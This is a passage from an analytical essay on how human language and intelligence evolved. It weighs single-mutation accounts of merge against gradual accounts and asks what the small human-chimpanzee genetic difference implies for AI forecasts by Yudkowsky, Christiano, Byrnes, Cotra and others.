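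Chomsky and his colleagues later reduced the innate part of grammar to almost nothing. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis et al., 2014), which Chomsky co-wrote, proposes that the core of that innate part is a single operation called merge. Merge takes two items and makes a set of them. It can combine "the" and "apples" into {the, apples}, then combine that set with "ate" to get {ate, {the, apples}}, and so on without limit. It can also combine a phrase with one of its own parts. In "guess what boys eat", the word "what" belongs both at the front, where people pronounce it, and after "eat", as the thing eaten.

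On this account, almost everything else that language needs is older than humans. Other mammals may be able to hear the difference between *b* and *p*, for example. The missing parts were merge, a stock of words, and some way to turn the results into speech or signs. Bolhuis and colleagues describe the origin of merge as a "relatively minor" change that happened in a single, rapid event. They cite the archaeological record, in which the first clearly symbolic objects, such as pierced shell beads, are about 100,000 years old, while anatomically modern humans go back about 200,000 years. They also point out that a child from England who grew up in northern Alaska would learn the local language as easily as any other child, so the language faculty has probably not changed much since people spread across the world.

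Worden and Bolhuis's group agree that language reused old machinery, but disagree about whether the last piece could have arrived all at once. Worden objects on grounds of probability. He assumes a population of about 10,000 people, or roughly 2<sup>13</sup>. If merge needed 24 bits of new design, the chance that a given person had them all by luck was 2<sup>−24</sup>, so the chance that anyone did was 2<sup>−11</sup>, or about one in 2,000. He says that an account can be dismissed if it needs an event with a probability below one in a billion.

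But 2<sup>−11</sup> is about one in 2,000, far more likely than one in a billion, and it is the chance in a single generation. According to *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*, supporters of a sudden origin place it between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago. That period contains about 5,600 generations, so on Worden's numbers the event should have happened two or three times. He adds that an innovation of fewer than 24 bits would be remarkably small, which is consistent with the very small change that Bolhuis and colleagues propose.

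Mutation rates lead to a similar answer. At one copying error per 10<sup>8</sup> letters, a specific change from one letter to another at a given position occurs about once in 150 million births. In a population of 10,000, that is once in 15,000 generations. If any of 100 different mutations could have had the same effect, one would have appeared about every 150 generations, though most new mutations disappear by chance while they are rare. The time available therefore doesn't rule out a single mutation, but it is doubtful whether changing one letter, or duplicating one gene, could give a brain a new mental operation.

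#### No half-merge

Supporters of a single mutation reply that merge must have arrived in one step because nobody can have half of it. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, call this argument a fallacy. They draw on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Merge is simple as a description of what the brain computes, but the neurons and genes that make the computation possible may still be complicated. Half-counting and half-walking upright are also hard to imagine, yet few biologists would attribute either ability to one mutation. Martins and Boeckx also know of no case in which a single mutation produced a wholly new behaviour.

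They then sketch a possible two-step history. People first became able to combine separate items, which is enough for nested sentences such as "the cat the dog chased escaped". In the second step, they became able to combine a phrase with its own parts, which allows links between words to cross, as in Swiss German. Crossed links need more memory, so this second ability might have come later.

In their reply, *All or nothing* (2019), Berwick and Chomsky reject the two steps. Each step is merge with an extra condition, either that the two items are separate or that one is part of the other. Plain merge has no such condition, so it is simpler than either supposed forerunner, and it must still appear at the end of the proposed history. But they accept that a simple operation may have taken many evolutionary steps, and that many steps came before merge. Both sides agree that a short description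 doesn't imply a simple origin.

Other critics doubt that language appeared suddenly. Lieberman (2015) argues in *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago* that language developed over millions of years from older abilities and that its main function was always communication. *Survival of the wittiest (not friendliest)*, from 2026, uses the same kind of grammatical theory as Chomsky and finds it compatible with gradual evolution.

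#### Big mutations and medium ones

The single-mutation account also makes a claim about probability. De Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020) tested that claim with a model in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*. They accepted the account's assumptions, including a small population and a very large advantage, and considered separately how often a mutation with a given advantage arises and how likely it is to take over once it exists.

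To answer the first question, they used a standard result about organisms that are already well adapted. Most beneficial mutations in such organisms help a little, and the number falls exponentially as the advantage grows. Experiments on a virus suggested an average advantage of about 2–3%, and the group rounded this up to one in 30 so as not to bias the result against large effects. Their formulas give these values:

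| Advantage in number of offspring | Share of beneficial mutations at least this strong | Chance that a mutation with this advantage takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 1% |
| 10% | 5% | 9% |
| 30% | 1 in 8,000 | 23% |
| 100% | 1 in 10 trillion | 49% |

A mutation that doubled the number of offspring would have a good chance of spreading, but it would almost never arise. When the group simulated a series of mutations that together doubled the number of offspring, nearly every run included at least one mutation with an advantage of 10–40%. The group concludes that language probably came from a moderate number of mutations with moderate effects.

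The result assumes that a virus is a good guide to human brains and that merge at first doubled the number of children born to people who had it, and either assumption may be wrong. If the early advantage was 10%, a single mutation is no longer so improbable. The model also treats an ability as an amount of advantage that builds up, so it can't show whether merge has parts that could evolve separately. It does refute the argument that many steps would have taken too long, because several mutations can spread at once.

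### A patch is short only for someone who has the file

The 26-kilobyte patch describes only the human changes to the ancestral genome. Growing a human brain also requires the rest of the genome (hundreds of megabytes), a cell that can read DNA, and a womb in which an embryo can grow. Anyone can download the chimpanzee genome, but nobody can run it on a computer and get a brain. Similarly, the short instruction "make the cells divide for longer" is useful to an engineer building a learning machine only if there is already a system in which dividing for longer produces more of something that works.

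The small size of the patch also doesn't show that the human brain is simple. Changing "off" to "on" in a spreadsheet program can make a complicated feature appear. The change takes one bit, but the feature may be thousands of lines long. A small difference between two programs shows only that one is easy to reach from the other. Both may be complicated, and the feature that distinguishes them may be the most complicated part.

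Worden gives the example of moles, which live underground and have little use for eyes. Suppose that one gene had switched off their eye development while the other genes for building an eye stayed intact. Descendants that returned to the surface could then regain eyes within a few generations, because the old instructions would only need to be switched back on. He uses this example to explain why his limit holds only for long-term averages. The same reasoning applies to the human brain, where a few changes may have released an ability that had taken millions of years to evolve.

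But an unused ability can't last indefinitely, because mutation gradually damages the instructions for it. Whatever the human changes released must therefore have been doing something else in the ancestor, such as keeping track of social relationships or planning the steps in using a tool. Apes do have abilities that rarely appear in the wild. The bonobo Kanzi learned to use symbols on a keyboard as an infant, while people were trying to teach his adoptive mother. *The origin of the human language faculty* concludes from his case that learning works better in childhood than in adulthood and that understanding is easier than producing. Kanzi's brain could do more with symbols than any wild bonobo needed to, but he never came close to human grammar, so it did not contain a complete language faculty that only needed the right upbringing.

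If something like this happened, the last step was a small change to an existing system, which supports part of the conclusion. The rest is weaker, because the size of the change is not evidence of how simple the system is, or how simple the ability released by the change is.

### Short instructions can take a long time to find

An answer that takes few bits to write down can still take a lot of work to find. A six-digit code for a safe takes only 20 bits, but a thief without it may need up to a million attempts. In an unstructured search, each extra bit doubles the work.

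A small genetic difference can be hard to evolve when it consists of several changes that are useless until all of them are present. Specifying two particular DNA letters and their replacements takes about 66 bits, or eight bytes. If neither change helps without the other, one of them first has to spread through the population by chance. A particular neutral change does this about once in 300 million generations, whatever the population size. Since either could come first, the pair would take about 150 million generations, or nearly four billion years. In real genomes, many different pairs may have the same effect, which shortens the wait in proportion to their number.

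Evolution finds a set of changes far faster when each one helps a little on its own, because selection keeps each partial success. The human changes took only about 250,000 generations, so most of the steps must have either helped individually or had many alternatives. This is better evidence that the last step was easy to find than the small size of the genetic difference. But it was easy only in a relative sense, because with an effective population of 10,000, the human lineage included at least 2.5 billion lives. If evolution added 20,000 bits of genetic information for the brain, that is about 125,000 lives per bit.

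We also know of only one lineage that made this step. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans had similar brains and just as much time. Perhaps selection did not favor the same changes in their environments, or perhaps the human path began with a rare accident. Yudkowsky adds in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that nobody exists to ask the question on planets where intelligence didn't evolve, so we were bound to find that evolution had succeeded here, however unlikely that was. This objection applies less to the speed of the last step than to the fact that it happened, because observers could also have evolved after a slow one.

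### How much of the gap is in the brain?

The claim that humans and chimpanzees differ greatly in learning is based on comparing adults, and much of the difference between adults comes from accumulated culture. If a small improvement in copying others is enough to start a long accumulation of knowledge, a small genetic change can lead to a very large gap, and we need not assume that the change contains the secret of intelligence.

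The brain's part isn't trivial, since chimpanzees raised in human homes learn little human culture. No experiment has measured how much the brain's learning system had to change for children to learn from other people as well as they do. A 10% improvement in some underlying ability could have been enough if accumulated culture magnified its effect, or the change could have been a new learning rule.

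### Writers on AI

Several AI forecasters have used the comparison between humans and apes, because human evolution is the only known case of a learning system reaching human-level intelligence.

Yudkowsky argues from how long human evolution took rather than from the number of bits. He finds no sign in the fossil record that each improvement in hominid brains took much longer than the one before. Natural selection produced these improvements through blind mutation. He argues that an AI that could redesign itself should do better because each improvement would make it a better designer. He expects such a system either to get stuck early or to accelerate very quickly.

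Yudkowsky's argument also depends on his claim that most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning that the human brain mainly processes information in a better way and is not just bigger. He reasons that if quadrupling the size of an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough, evolution would have done it much sooner, because organ size can change quickly under strong selection. Selection could have tripled the brain's size in a few hundred generations, but a bigger brain also needs more food and makes birth harder, so the timing of its growth may have depended on changes in diet and anatomy, not on better algorithms. The neuron counts and shared cell types favour the simpler view that the human brain is a larger version of an ape's, although neither would reveal a difference in how connections change during learning.

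Yudkowsky's second argument is about energy. The brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and evolution should increase that share until an extra unit of energy would produce as many descendants if it went to the immune system instead. Human brains settled at a much larger size than their ancestors', so extra neurons must have become more valuable, and Yudkowsky thinks better algorithms made them so. Cooking could also have led to larger brains by making energy easier to obtain, and culture could have done so by giving extra neurons more to learn. Yudkowsky acknowledges the possible role of culture, and lists as an open problem how much credit belongs to individual intelligence and how much to a one-time gain from accumulating knowledge.

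#### Was evolution trying?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered this kind of argument in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He accepts that a fairly small change may separate apes from humans, but he attributes this to what evolution was selecting for. Selection did little to favor science, technology or culture in chimpanzees, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for millions of years. Progress looked sudden when circumstances changed and selection began to favor such abilities. By contrast, AI developers work on useful abilities all the time, so they should find the easy improvements as they go. Christiano therefore expects AI to improve quickly but without a comparable jump.

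He grants that if evolution had been selecting mainly for technological ability all along, the human case would be evidence that a threefold increase in computing power and a little tuning could greatly increase what a system can do. The strength of his explanation depends on how useful learning from others was to apes. Wild chimpanzees do have traditions, so selection acted on this ability to some extent. But those traditions are mostly simple, and a better memory for complicated techniques helps little when there are none to remember. The argument also assumes that developers aim at the right abilities. If they overlook an important one until late, AI capabilities could jump in the same way.

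#### The cortex as a general learner

Jacob Cannell, a software engineer, offered another reading in "The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine", posted on LessWrong in 2015. He thinks the cortex uses one general learning method everywhere, and that the genome supplies the initial layout, the learning rules and the drives, while experience supplies nearly everything else. Part of his evidence comes from animals in which surgeons redirected nerve fibres from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. In ferrets operated on soon after birth, that area began to respond to visual patterns. In Cannell's view, humans are primates with about three times as many neurons, plus language, and culture explains most of what they achieve.

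The ferret experiments support the idea of a general learning method but not of a completely uniform cortex. The redirected area developed a less orderly map of visual patterns than a normal visual area has, and the animals saw less sharply with it. The genome evidently prepares different areas for different jobs, and some of the human genetic changes may have adjusted that preparation.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, developed a related view in "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety" (2022). He estimates that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, learns from scratch, meaning that its output is of no use to the animal until it has learned something. The rest, mainly the brainstem and the hypothalamus, contains innate reflexes and drives that steer the learning. This division fits the small genome well. It also suggests that a small set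 of human-specific genetic changes could enlarge the learning part, change its settings and timetable, and adjust drives such as interest in other people.

In "Foom & Doom", a pair of posts from 2025, Byrnes expects that human learning relies on a fairly simple core method that researchers haven't discovered yet. Once they do, he expects that a small team with modest computing power could move quickly from weak systems to very capable ones. The genetic evidence is compatible with a simple core method but doesn't establish one. The genome can hold 775 megabytes, which is enough for a complicated method, and nobody knows how much of the conserved DNA is involved in learning. If apes or mice already had the core method, the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees isn't evidence of how simple that method is.

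Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, drew a similar conclusion from a different fact in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Animals have been evolving to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so human skill at these may come from the genome. Mathematics and programming are too recent for people to have evolved to do them. Since people learn these well too, he suggested, humans may have a better general method of learning than current AI. The argument supports a general method but doesn't show that it is recent. An old method could have become much more useful when people began to teach each other.

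#### Genome size and the cost of AI

In her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used the genome to help estimate how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. The report compares several natural processes that produced human intelligence.

One of these, the genome anchor, treats evolution as a training process and the genome as the set of numbers it adjusts. The human genome has about 7.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> bytes, so the AI would have about as many adjustable numbers. Evolution tests a genome over a lifetime, so each trial is long, around 10<sup>9</sup> seconds. If the system runs at about the estimated speed of a human brain, 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and needs about one trial for each number, the total is

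10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> × 7.5 × 10<sup>8</sup> = 7.5 × 10<sup>32</sup> operations.

Cotra's central figure for this anchor is similar, about 10<sup>33</sup>, but she gave the anchor only a tenth of the weight in her overall forecast. Another anchor counts the computation in the brains of all animals since the first neurons evolved, and comes to about 10<sup>41</sup>.

It would be a mistake to put the human patch into the first calculation in place of the whole genome, because the result would cover only the last step, for someone who already had a machine that learned as well as an ape. The patch is 26,000 bytes and the genome is 750 million, so the substitution would reduce the estimate by a factor of almost 29,000, to about 3 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations.

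### The last step and the earlier ones

The small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees is evidence that the step from ape-level to human-level learning was short, but not that ape-level learning is easy to reach. Most of the selection that shaped the human brain happened before the two lineages split, and it produced, among other things, the circuits for choosing actions, the layered cortex and the drives that direct an infant's attention. If the whole path to human-level learning is difficult, a short last step means that nearly all the difficulty lies in the earlier part.

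Some AI researchers have concluded from evolution that the last step was simple. In "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990), the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the ability to move about and sense the world took most of evolutionary time to develop, so language and reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal has it. He therefore built robots that could get around a room before trying to make them reason. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the study of how systems learn from reward, said in a September 2025 interview with Patel that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is a thin layer on top.

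However, the time a step took is an imperfect measure of its difficulty. Evolution may have taken hundreds of millions of years over the earlier steps because few animals gained anything from learning more, or because simple nervous systems were good enough. Engineers can also skip steps that evolution had to take. A computer, for example, doesn't need neurons that survive on sugar.

Language models make the order of the steps look less fixed than Brooks supposed. They can write fluently and solve difficult mathematical problems without first learning ape skills such as climbing, foraging and recognising a rival. But they learn from text that people wrote, so they start with the accumulated results of human culture, which our ancestors didn't have when the human lineage began. The small difference between the human and chimpanzee genomes doesn't show whether a system could acquire the same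 abilities without human text.
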